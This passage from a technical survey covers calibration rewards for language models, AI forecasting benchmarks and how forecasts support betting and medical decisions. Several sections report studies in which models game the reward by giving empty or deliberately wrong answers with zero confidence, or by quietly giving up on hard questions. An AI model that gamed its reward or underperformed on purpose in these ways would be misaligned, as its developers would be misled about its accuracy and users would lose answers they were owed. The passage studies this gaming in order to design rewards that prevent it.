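Removing the division takes a small change to the code, and several forecasting projects have made it. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) removed it in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, before Bereket and Leskovec explained the bias. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without the division. The forecasting company Mantic also trains without it, according to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Outside event forecasting, *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also removes the division, citing Bereket and Leskovec.

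Not everyone uses the fix. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still presents GRPO with division as the typical way to train models on rewards for calibrated confidence.

The division is meant to keep updates at a similar size across questions. After removing it, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues found that some answers switched between English and Chinese or contained gibberish, and they added penalties to reduce this. *GDPO* (2026) trained small models to use software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Without the division, a model with 1.5 billion parameters never learned the format, while with standard GRPO it got the format right 76% of the time. The paper proposes normalising each reward separately within the group, which would bring the bias back for a proper score.

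A divisor that doesn't depend on the question's outcome would avoid the tilt. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) divides by a running average of the standard deviation over all questions. In its tests on models that answer questions about images, this gave results that differed from those with GRPO's usual scaling by no more than repeated runs differed from each other. However, those models were trained towards set target probabilities, not random outcomes.

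*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that directly outputs a probability for every option. One way to train such a model is to sample an option and give it a reward of 1 minus its probability if it is correct, and minus its probability if it is wrong. The expected update is exactly half the one from minimising the Brier score. When the correct answer is known, developers can therefore minimise the score directly, without reinforcement learning, and avoid the noise from sampling.

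Removing the division preserves the reward's incentive, even if it is a bad one. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trained models with a reward for correct answers only, without the division or the penalty for leaving the original model. Accuracy rose during training, but the models' confidence became worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

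## Can a proper score lead a model to give wrong answers?

In ordinary forecasting, someone else chooses the event to predict, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. A language model that answers a question and states its confidence is predicting whether its own answer is correct, so it partly chooses the event by choosing the answer. If the reward depends only on how well the confidence matches the outcome, the model can get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0.

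Suppose a coding agent has to fix a software fault and state the probability that its fix works. Given what the agent knows, its best fix has a 0.7 probability of working. If the reward is minus the Brier score and the agent honestly reports 0.7, its expected reward is −(0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = −0.21. If it submits an empty change with a confidence of 0, it earns 0, the highest possible reward.

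The Brier score is still strictly proper, since the best confidence to report for any given fix is s, the probability that it works. But an agent that chooses its own fix can also remove the part of the expected loss that comes from randomness, s(1 − s), by choosing a fix that is certain to fail and reporting zero confidence. A fix that is certain to work would score equally well, but failure is much easier to guarantee.

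Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observed this in practice in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They took a model already trained to answer questions correctly and trained it further with the Brier reward alone. It began to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy was 0, but its Brier score and ECE were also 0, which is the best possible value for both.

### Why a reward for correctness alone encourages guessing

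Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. The expected reward is the probability that the answer is correct, whatever confidence the model states, so the model loses nothing by presenting a guess as certain.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that language models produce confident, plausible falsehoods partly because evaluations based on accuracy reward unwarranted guessing. They also argue that training to predict the next word creates some of these errors before evaluations reinforce them. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), compares the models to students who guess on hard exam questions. According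 to OpenAI's article of the same title, hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

A penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining worthwhile when a model is unsure enough. Kalai and colleagues consider a test that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model has probability s of being right, answering has an expected score of s − (1 − s)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when s is above t. With a penalty of 9 points, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. However, each penalty suits only people with one threshold, whereas a model that reported its confidence honestly would let everyone apply their own.

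Correctness rewards also do little to fix a model's existing overconfidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training Qwen3-8B to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. It measures the model's confidence as the probability of the token that states the decision. Reinforcement learning with a correctness reward gave 88.8% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 10.7%, while direct training with the log loss gave 88.1% and 3.9%.

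According to the paper, the reinforcement-trained model has already decided by the end of its reasoning, so the final token just copies the decision with a probability close to 1. Almost none of the answers sampled from the original model had calibrated probabilities, so reinforcement learning had no better examples to reinforce.

### RLCR: correctness minus the Brier score

Damani and colleagues combine the two rewards in a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence, and its reward is

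y − (p − y)².

The expected value of the first term is s, and the expected Brier score is (p − s)² + s(1 − s). The expected reward is therefore

s − s(1 − s) − (p − s)² = s² − (p − s)².

The confidence appears only in the last term, so the model does best by reporting a confidence of s. An honest model scores s² on average, which increases with s, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. The agent in the example now scores 0.49 for its best fix and 0 for an empty change.

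The next table shows the expected reward for reporting an honest confidence under several reward functions. A reward function encourages deliberate mistakes wherever this expected reward is below 0, which is what a certainly wrong answer earns.

| Success probability s | Brier alone | RLCR | Correctness minus twice the Brier score | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
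| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The log loss fails because no finite bonus for a correct answer is large enough. Let λ be the bonus and s the probability that the answer is correct. With any proper loss, an honest model's average score is λs − H(s), where H(s) is the lowest expected loss at s. This score increases with s as long as λ is at least the slope of H, which is largest at s = 0. For the Brier score, that slope is 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the log loss, the slope is log((1 − s)/s), which grows without limit as s approaches 0.

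No finite bonus therefore makes the log loss safe at every success probability s. With a bonus of 1, a deliberately wrong answer scores better whenever s is below about 0.65. A bonus of 5 lowers this threshold to about 0.02. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus exists if the proper loss is bounded.

RLCR doesn't discourage guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of success still earns slightly more than no answer if the model reports a confidence of about 0.1. The reward also gives a weaker incentive to improve on hard questions than on easy ones. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Under a correctness reward, both improvements would add 0.10.

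### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often be uncertain. They used GRPO but left out its division by the standard deviation, because that step would have distorted the Brier reward. They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

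| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. The model trained only on correctness gave a confidence above 0.9 for nearly every answer, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

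On unfamiliar questions, training with the correctness reward made the model less well calibrated than the base model. RLCR's calibration error was less than half that of the correctness reward, but its stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, which is large. So a company that acted only on answers with a stated confidence above 0.9 could not assume that nine in ten were correct. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same unfamiliar question, the RLCR model's confidences in the different answers often added up to more than 1, although only one answer could be right.

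The averages also don't show that the correctness-trained model looked well calibrated on the common-sense questions by coincidence. It stated a confidence of 85% to 100% for almost everything, without distinguishing between easy and hard questions, and all the models answered about 90% of the common-sense questions correctly.

RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Without this analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose to only 0.09. Asking the model trained for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

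RLCR improved calibration more in some models than in others. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with the correctness reward. For the newer Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36.

Damani and colleagues also tested the log loss. In an artificial task, the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the log loss and a bonus of 1, it learned to do this almost every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. With RLCR, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the log loss had an accuracy of 59.5% and an ECE of 0.07, both only slightly worse than with RLCR.

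### Which rewards can a model game?

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that models do exploit such rewards on real datasets. They call this "confidence reward hacking". Their theory covers any reward that pays f(p) for a correct answer and g(p) for a wrong one, so the bonus for being correct can depend on the stated confidence. They prove that such a reward never favours dishonest confidence or deliberate mistakes if and only if it meets two conditions:

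1. The slopes of f and g are (1 − p)w(p) and −p·w(p), for some weight w(p) that is never negative.
2. As p approaches 0, f is at least as high as g.

The first condition makes the reward proper, with w as its threshold weight. The second condition rules out deliberate mistakes. A model can always give a wrong answer on purpose and state a confidence near 0, but this doesn't help if a correct answer at that confidence would earn at least as much.

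RLCR only just meets the second condition, since correct and wrong answers both earn 0 at a confidence of 0. If the developer doubles the weight of the Brier score, a correct answer with a confidence of 0 earns −1 and a wrong one still earns 0, so the condition fails. The correctness reward meets both conditions, but only because w is zero everywhere, so it gives no incentive for honest confidence.

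Tan and colleagues also show that, apart from added constants, every reward that meets the conditions is a weighted sum of the tests described by Kalai and colleagues. A model that states a confidence of 0.7 in effect answers on every test with a threshold below 0.7 and abstains on the others. A deliberately wrong answer never scores better than abstaining on any test, so it can't raise the total.

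When a reward breaks the second condition, a model gets the most reward by giving up completely on some questions and answering the rest as well as possible. With the doubled Brier score, giving up gets more reward whenever s is below 0.5. With the log loss and a bonus of 1, the threshold is about 0.65.

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B with each reward. The table shows accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified, a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random. Its questions are harder when the missing paragraphs are relevant.

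| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The doubled Brier score reduced accuracy by 16% on easy questions and by 54% on hard ones, relative to the correctness reward. This fits the theory, because more of the hard questions have a success probability below 0.5. The log loss, which has a higher limit, reduced accuracy more. RLCR's weaker incentive to improve on hard questions had little visible effect.

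The results on other datasets are less regular. On BigMath, the doubled Brier score barely changed accuracy, even on hard problems (31.9%, compared with 32.3% for the correctness reward). On another mathematics dataset, DeepMath-103K, it reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty, although the model trained with the correctness reward solved 53% of the easy problems. The theory identifies when a model would gain by giving up, but it doesn't predict whether the model will learn to do so, or whether it will give up only on questions where that raises its reward. Tan and colleagues leave this for future work.

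Developers could easily miss selective gaming because overall accuracy may still rise during training, and calibration will look excellent, even as the model stops trying to answer the hardest questions correctly.

The gaming models sometimes replied "Unknown" when they would probably have been wrong. Some users might welcome this, but the reward sets the same confidence threshold for every user. Suppose testing a proposed fix costs a company 1 unit, and a working fix is worth 5 units. The company should test any fix with a success probability above 0.2. An agent that follows the incentives of the doubled Brier score would withhold a fix with a 0.4 probability of success, even though testing it would gain the company 1 unit on average.

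A developer can still use the log loss by giving it less weight and limiting how low the confidence can go. Tan and colleagues allowed only confidences between about 0.005 and 0.995 and multiplied the log loss by 0.19. With these settings, the model could not gain by giving wrong answers, and its accuracy was close to that of the model trained for correctness.

### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

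Rewards that meet both conditions can still penalise errors differently. Under RLCR, overstating the success probability lowers expected reward as much as understating it by the same amount. Tan and colleagues also tested a "Brier-log hybrid", which gives a reward of p, the stated probability, for a correct answer and p + log(1 − p) for a wrong one. If the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the hybrid's expected reward by 0.130, while stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.047. Under RLCR, either error lowers it by 0.04. The hybrid's threshold weight is 1/(1 − p), which is largest at high confidences.

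Other rewards in the set have the opposite tendency. The most extreme, called Overconfidence-1000, would subtract about 0.004 for stating 0.9 and 0.006 for stating 0.5. Both penalties are so small that the reward depends almost entirely on whether the answer is correct.

These differences matter only when the model falls short of the optimum. In most of the experiments, the models' average errors followed the expected order. On BigMath, the model trained with Overconfidence-1000 was almost as overconfident as the one trained on correctness, while the models trained with RLCR and the hybrid were well calibrated.

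A reward that can't be gamed doesn't guarantee good answers. The hybrid meets both conditions, but the model trained with it solved 33% of the easy problems in DeepMath-103K, compared with 51% for RLCR.

### Scoring only the confidence

Another way to prevent deliberate mistakes is to avoid training the answer on the proper score. Damani and colleagues applied the Brier reward only to the tokens in which the model analyses its uncertainty and states its confidence, so training no longer reinforced bad answers for being well calibrated. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but calibration was worse than with RLCR, with an expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA of 0.08 compared with 0.03.

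Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this without reinforcement learning. The model first answers a question. Their method then reads off the probability πᵢ that the model gives to each possible confidence i from 0 to 100, and minimises

Σ πᵢ (y − i/100)².

This is the expected Brier score of the confidence the model would write. It is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being correct. Because the formula includes all 101 numbers, training doesn't depend on which one the model samples.

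Training on HotpotQA lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on that dataset from 0.48 to 0.04, and Ministral-8B's from 0.68 to 0.10. Training with the same loss lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE only from 0.63 to 0.42.

### Several answers, and confidence in the reasoning

A doctor may want several possible diagnoses with a probability for each. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers, each with a confidence. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score. Each correct answer earns a full point, but each answer's Brier penalty is divided by three, so the model gains nothing by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

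On a medical diagnosis dataset, the model's first answers had an expected calibration error of 0.01, about the same as with single-answer RLCR. But only 43% of them were correct, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

On difficult HotpotQA questions, the three-answer model was less well calibrated than single-answer RLCR, with an ECE of 0.31 for its first answer compared with 0.13. Its three confidences tended to add up to 1, although the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. A lower total would have earned a higher reward, but the model produced lower totals too rarely during training to learn this. Reinforcement learning could strengthen only what the model already produced, as with the correctness-trained models that Yaldiz and colleagues studied.

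*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) adds a second stated confidence, r, that the reasoning is correct. Its reward is the RLCR reward minus a multiple of (p − r)² when the answer is correct and minus a multiple of r² when it is wrong. This reward still gives no incentive for wrong answers, because a model that states 0 for both confidences earns 0 whether its answer is right or wrong.

But the reward is no longer proper for p. The second penalty pulls r down, and the first pulls p towards r. If both penalties have a weight of 1, the best answer confidence is s/(1 + s(1 − s)), or about 0.58 when the true probability is 0.7.

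Even so, this reward gave better calibration than RLCR on unfamiliar questions. Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on six datasets of other kinds. The average ECE was 0.16 with this reward, 0.20 with RLCR and 0.50 with the correctness reward. Accuracy was 47.3%, 46.0% and 47.6%, respectively.

A reward that favours understatement might help because models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but that can't be the whole explanation. When Lee and Lee kept only the penalty for wrong answers, the best confidence to report for an answer was again the true probability, and the ECE was slightly lower still, at 0.15.

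## Do forecasters with better scores support better decisions?

As of late 2026, the best AI forecasters score about as well as the best human ones. These scores don't show whether people who use the AI forecasts make better decisions, and few researchers have checked. Most of the evidence comes from betting, where the price of a bet sets the decision threshold, and from medicine, where doctors weigh missed cases against unnecessary treatment.

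### Where AI forecasters stand

Metaculus runs the FutureEval tournaments, in which AI forecasting bots compete with ten professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals as a team beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 their lead was 20 points. Only the best bots have caught up. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot.

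Averages like these can hide how often each side had the better score. In the spring season the professionals led by an average of 1.25 points, also too little to be significant, but Metaculus found that they had the better score on 64% of the questions. The bots almost closed the gap in the average by scoring much better on some of the others.

ForecastBench, another live benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* presents results from July 2026 in which several systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that superforecasters led systems from late 2025 by 0.017 Brier points. Good Judgment,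 a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024 while the AI systems keep improving. The institute accepts that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time. The Metaculus comparison doesn't have this problem, because its professionals answered the same questions as the bots.

Bots also compete with the public in the Metaculus Cup, and de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that one was in first place on August 20, 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. But Alexander lists conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, among the remaining challenges. People choosing between actions often need conditional forecasts.

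### What a forecast adds to the market price

Market prices are harder to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's forecasters with the market prices they had received with the questions. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August 2026, 442 scored worse than the price, and none was significantly better after correction for the number of tests. A forecaster that copies the price gets a good score but gives no new information to a user who can already see the price.

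*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that scored worse than the consensus of liquid prediction markets, but a combination of the two scored better than the consensus alone. Someone with access to the market could therefore benefit from a forecaster that scores worse than the market.

In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) found evidence that such benefits might lie early in a market's life. They asked ten models to forecast 150 markets at five points in each market's life, without showing them the price. Over all forecasts, the Brier score of the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 7% worse than the market's. It was 17% better just after the markets opened and 83% worse just before they closed.

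When Claude's forecast differed from the market price by more than 0.20, its success depended on how close the price was to 0.50. Claude won 81% of these disagreements when the price was between 0.40 and 0.60, but only 20% when it was below 0.10 or above 0.90. A user who followed Claude only in the first case might have gained, even though Claude lost to the market on average. Lee and colleagues caution that they have not validated this as a trading rule.

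### Training on outcomes has improved scores

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, trained small language models to forecast the next day's events. Their system writes yes-or-no questions from 72 websites and selects 500 a day. The models search the web and give a probability for each question. A day later, the system looks up the outcomes and updates the models, using the negative Brier score as the reward. The researchers discarded the roughly 36% of questions whose outcomes were not available in time.

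After eight daily rounds, three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters had generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and ECE on a common set of 500 questions. They also did better on question formats they had not trained on. However, they could visit prediction-market sites, so they may partly have learned to look up prices.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) blocked those sites. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, on 2,113 past questions from Polymarket and tested it on 265 later ones. They kept only questions with a market price between 0.10 and 0.90. The model could make up to three web searches, and filters removed anything published after the forecast date. The table gives Brier scores for all the test questions and for the 104 with a price between 0.30 and 0.70.

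| Forecaster | All questions | Uncertain questions |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.189 | 0.232 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Trained Qwen model | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |

The trained model scored better than all four commercial models in the test, at about 5% of Claude's cost. But its lead over Claude is tiny for a test of 265 questions, and both it and Claude scored worse than a forecaster who always answers 0.5. Since the Brier score weights all decision thresholds equally, someone who doesn't know their threshold would do slightly better by assuming 0.5 for every question than by following either model.

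Training also lowered the model's ECE from 0.185 to 0.128. Part of the remaining error is sampling noise, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.07 with ten bins of about 26 questions each.

These questions were unusually hard for models without access to prices. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested four Claude models on a broader sample of Polymarket questions. Without web search, the models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for the base rate.

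The two training studies and the AlphaBet study measured only scores, not what anyone would have gained or lost by acting on the forecasts.

### Turning forecasts into bets

Prophet Arena, the benchmark behind *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, measures this with simulated bets. Its evaluation covers 1,367 events on the prediction market Kalshi that ended before October 11, 2025, about three quarters of them in sports. Each event has one or more yes-or-no markets, such as one for each team in a championship.

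A "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens, and a "No" contract pays $1 if it doesn't. If "Yes" costs q, "No" costs about 1 − q. For each market, the benchmark spends $1 on "Yes" if the model's forecast is at least q and on "No" otherwise, so the decision threshold is the price, which differs from market to market. A model's return is the average payout per dollar, so a return below 1 is a loss.

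The paper gives an example in which the forecast with the better Brier score loses money. An event has a true probability of 0.60 and a price of 0.50. A forecast of 0.45 has an excess Brier loss of 0.0225, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 0.90. But the first forecast leads the bettor to buy "No", which returns an average of 0.80 per unit staked, while the second leads the bettor to buy "Yes", which returns 1.20. As in the software example, only errors that cross the threshold, here the price, do harm.

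The next table shows some of the 24 forecasters, one of which is the market. Ranks are in brackets, and the last column includes 95% confidence intervals.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 0.184 (1) | 0.042 (4) | 0.943 ± 0.042 (6) |
| Market price | 0.187 (3) | 0.069 (19) | 0.899 ± 0.043 (10) |
| o3 | 0.188 (5) | 0.030 (1) | 0.959 ± 0.109 (5) |
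| Grok-4 | 0.189 (6) | 0.043 (5) | 0.864 ± 0.052 (21) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 (10) | 0.054 (11) | 0.982 ± 0.093 (1) |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 (16) | 0.058 (12) | 0.970 ± 0.104 (2) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 (20) | 0.060 (13) | 0.805 ± 0.040 (24) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 (24) | 0.165 (24) | 0.884 ± 0.058 (14) |

All the forecasters lost money. The rankings by Brier score and ECE are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The correlation between Brier score and return is only 0.17.

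The betting rule makes returns very noisy because it always requires a full-dollar bet, even when the forecast barely differs from the price. A dollar spent on contracts at 2 cents each returns either $50 or nothing, so a few long shots can decide a model's rank. The paper also reports Sharpe ratios, which divide the average profit by its volatility. Claude Opus 4.1 falls from first to fourteenth on that measure. But all the ratios are negative, so for a given average loss, more volatility improves the ratio.

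### A good Brier score that ruins the bettor

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* also describes two forecasters to show that a risk-averse bettor may need calibration more than a good Brier score. An event happens half of the time, and contracts for "Yes" and "No" both cost 0.50. A bold forecaster always gives a probability of 0 or 1 and is occasionally wrong. A cautious forecaster gives 2/3 in three quarters of the cases, and the event happens in two thirds of those. It gives 0 in the remaining cases, where the event never happens.

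The bettor values wealth by its logarithm, so at any prices they do best by dividing all their money between "Yes" and "No" in proportion to the forecast probabilities. If the bold forecaster gives "Yes" a probability of 1, the bettor puts everything on "Yes" and loses it all if the forecast is wrong. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, even a tiny chance of this makes the expected value of following the bold forecaster minus infinity.

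We can test the example by letting the bold forecaster be wrong 5% of the time and making its forecasts slightly less extreme. The bettor starts with 1 unit, and the last column is the average logarithm of the bettor's final wealth.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Average log wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold, gives 0 or 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | −∞ |
| Bold, gives 0.0001 or 0.9999 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.23 |
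| Bold, gives 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.45 |
| Cautious | 0.167 | 0 | 0.22 |

Moving the bold forecasts by 0.0001 reverses the result, even though the forecaster is still overconfident and the Brier score and ECE barely change. The example therefore depends on forecasts of exactly 0 and 1, and on a bettor who takes them literally and considers ruin infinitely bad.

The paper suggests that the same conclusion would hold with a less extreme utility function, but this is true only if the bold forecaster is wrong often enough. As its error rate approaches zero, the bettor almost always doubles their money, so anyone for whom ruin is only finitely bad will prefer the bold forecaster once the error rate is low enough. A bettor who values wealth by its square root, one of the paper's other utility functions, prefers it when its error rate is below 19%. The bold forecaster has the better Brier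 score only when its error rate is below 17%, so this bettor prefers it whenever it has the better Brier score.

The log loss would have ranked the two forecasters correctly for the original bettor in every row, because at even prices the bettor's average log wealth equals log 2 minus the forecaster's log loss. The example is a good argument for choosing a score that matches the user's losses, but a weak one for preferring calibration to proper scores.

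### Net benefit in medicine

Medical researchers have a standard way to judge risk models by their decisions. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision Curve Analysis*, start from the decision threshold t for treatment. If t is 0.10, nine unnecessary treatments are as bad as one missed case. The net benefit of a model is then

(true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t),

where n is the number of patients. True positives are patients who have the disease and receive treatment, and false positives are those who receive it unnecessarily.

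Suppose half of 1,000 patients have a 15% risk of a disease and the other half have a 45% risk. A model underestimates these risks, predicting 8% and 35%. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above a threshold of 10%, they treat only the second half, which includes 225 patients with the disease and 275 without it. The net benefit is 0.225 − 0.275/9, or 0.194. Treating everyone would give 0.300 − 0.700/9, or 0.222, so the doctors would do better to treat everyone than to follow the model.

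| Threshold | Treat no one | Treat everyone | Follow the model | Follow the true risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.194 | 0.222 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.125 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| 40% | 0 | −0.167 | 0 | 0.042 |

A decision curve plots these values over the range of plausible thresholds. Here the model is harmful at 10%, as good as possible at 20% and useless at 40%. Its expected Brier score is 0.195, better than the 0.210 of a forecaster that gives everyone the average risk of 30%. Yet at a threshold of 10%, that forecaster leads to better decisions, because doctors who use it treat everyone.

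At any given threshold, a model with higher net benefit leads to decisions with lower expected loss. The Brier score, by contrast, also counts performance at thresholds that no doctor would use.

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, used simulations to find when miscalibrated models do worse than treating everyone or no one. This sometimes happened when a model underestimated risk and the threshold was below the disease's overall frequency, as in the example, or when a model overestimated risk and the threshold was above that frequency. Models with overly extreme forecasts could be harmful in both ways.

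Models with forecasts too close to the average risk were never harmful. If the treatment threshold is below the average, such a model's forecast falls below the threshold only for patients whose true risk is even lower, so it is right not to treat them. Overconfidence, which GRPO's division by the standard deviation encourages, is therefore the more dangerous error for someone with a sensible default.

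Hospitals have used models with serious faults. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a model that hundreds of US hospitals had installed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They examined 38,455 hospital stays. At the alert level they studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 that involved sepsis.

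By these figures, 12.1% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 5.4% of the others. The alert therefore helps only hospitals whose risk threshold for examining a patient more closely is between those two numbers. A hospital with a 5% threshold would do better to examine everyone, which has a net benefit of 0.017, compared with 0.014 for following the alert. A hospital with a 15% threshold would do better to ignore the alerts.

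A later study of the same model, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), measured how often it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without. It did so 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time when the study used predictions from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. Even the model's apparent skill seems to have come partly from detecting what doctors already suspected, which is of little help to them.

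### How often do the rankings disagree?

Prophet Arena's 24 forecasters form 276 pairs. In 123 of them (45%), the forecaster with the better Brier score had the lower return. Chance would give about 50%. Brier score and ECE rank the forecasters in opposite orders in only 50 pairs (18%).

But most of the differences in return could be chance. Only ten pairs of forecasters have confidence intervals that don't overlap, and they all include Llama 4 Scout, which had the lowest return. In all ten, the forecaster with the better Brier score also had the higher return, so the data contain no clear case of a better score leading to worse bets. Requiring that the intervals don't overlap is a strict test, though, and comparing bets on the same markets might reveal more real differences.

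Other evidence is also inconclusive. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites M6, a financial forecasting competition that highlighted the difference between predictive skill and profitable decisions. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) asked four models for probabilities and a virtual $100 bet on each of 104 matches. It reports that decision quality can differ even when predictions don't. But the models chose their own bets, so the results reflect their betting as well as their forecasts.

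To settle the question, researchers would need to specify users' costs before anyone knows the outcomes, apply several forecasters to the same cases, and add up the costs of the resulting decisions. They would compare these totals with what users could achieve without the forecasters, using market prices or their own judgement. They would also need outcomes for the cases in which nobody acted and, if people can override the forecasts, would need to assign forecasters to users at random.

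Above all, the study would have to be large. With Prophet Arena's 1,367 events, the uncertainty in the difference between two models' returns is about ±0.06, even for models with relatively narrow intervals. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take roughly 12,000 events, or fewer if the models often place the same bets.

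## Do language models act on the probabilities they state?

In the betting and medical examples, a fixed rule or a doctor turned the forecast into an action. A language model agent often estimates its chance of completing a task or causing harm, and then itself decides whether to go ahead, decline or ask a human.

Whether an agent should change a company's software without a review, ask for a review, or decline the task depends on the costs and the probability that the change works. Suppose a working change is worth 5 units, an unreviewed faulty one costs 20, and a review costs 1 and always catches the fault. If the change works with probability s, the average payoff is 5s − 20(1 − s) for going ahead without a review, 5s − 1 for asking for a review, and 0 for declining. The agent should decline if s is below 0.20, ask for a review if s is between 0.20 and 0.95, and go ahead without one only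 if s is above 0.95.

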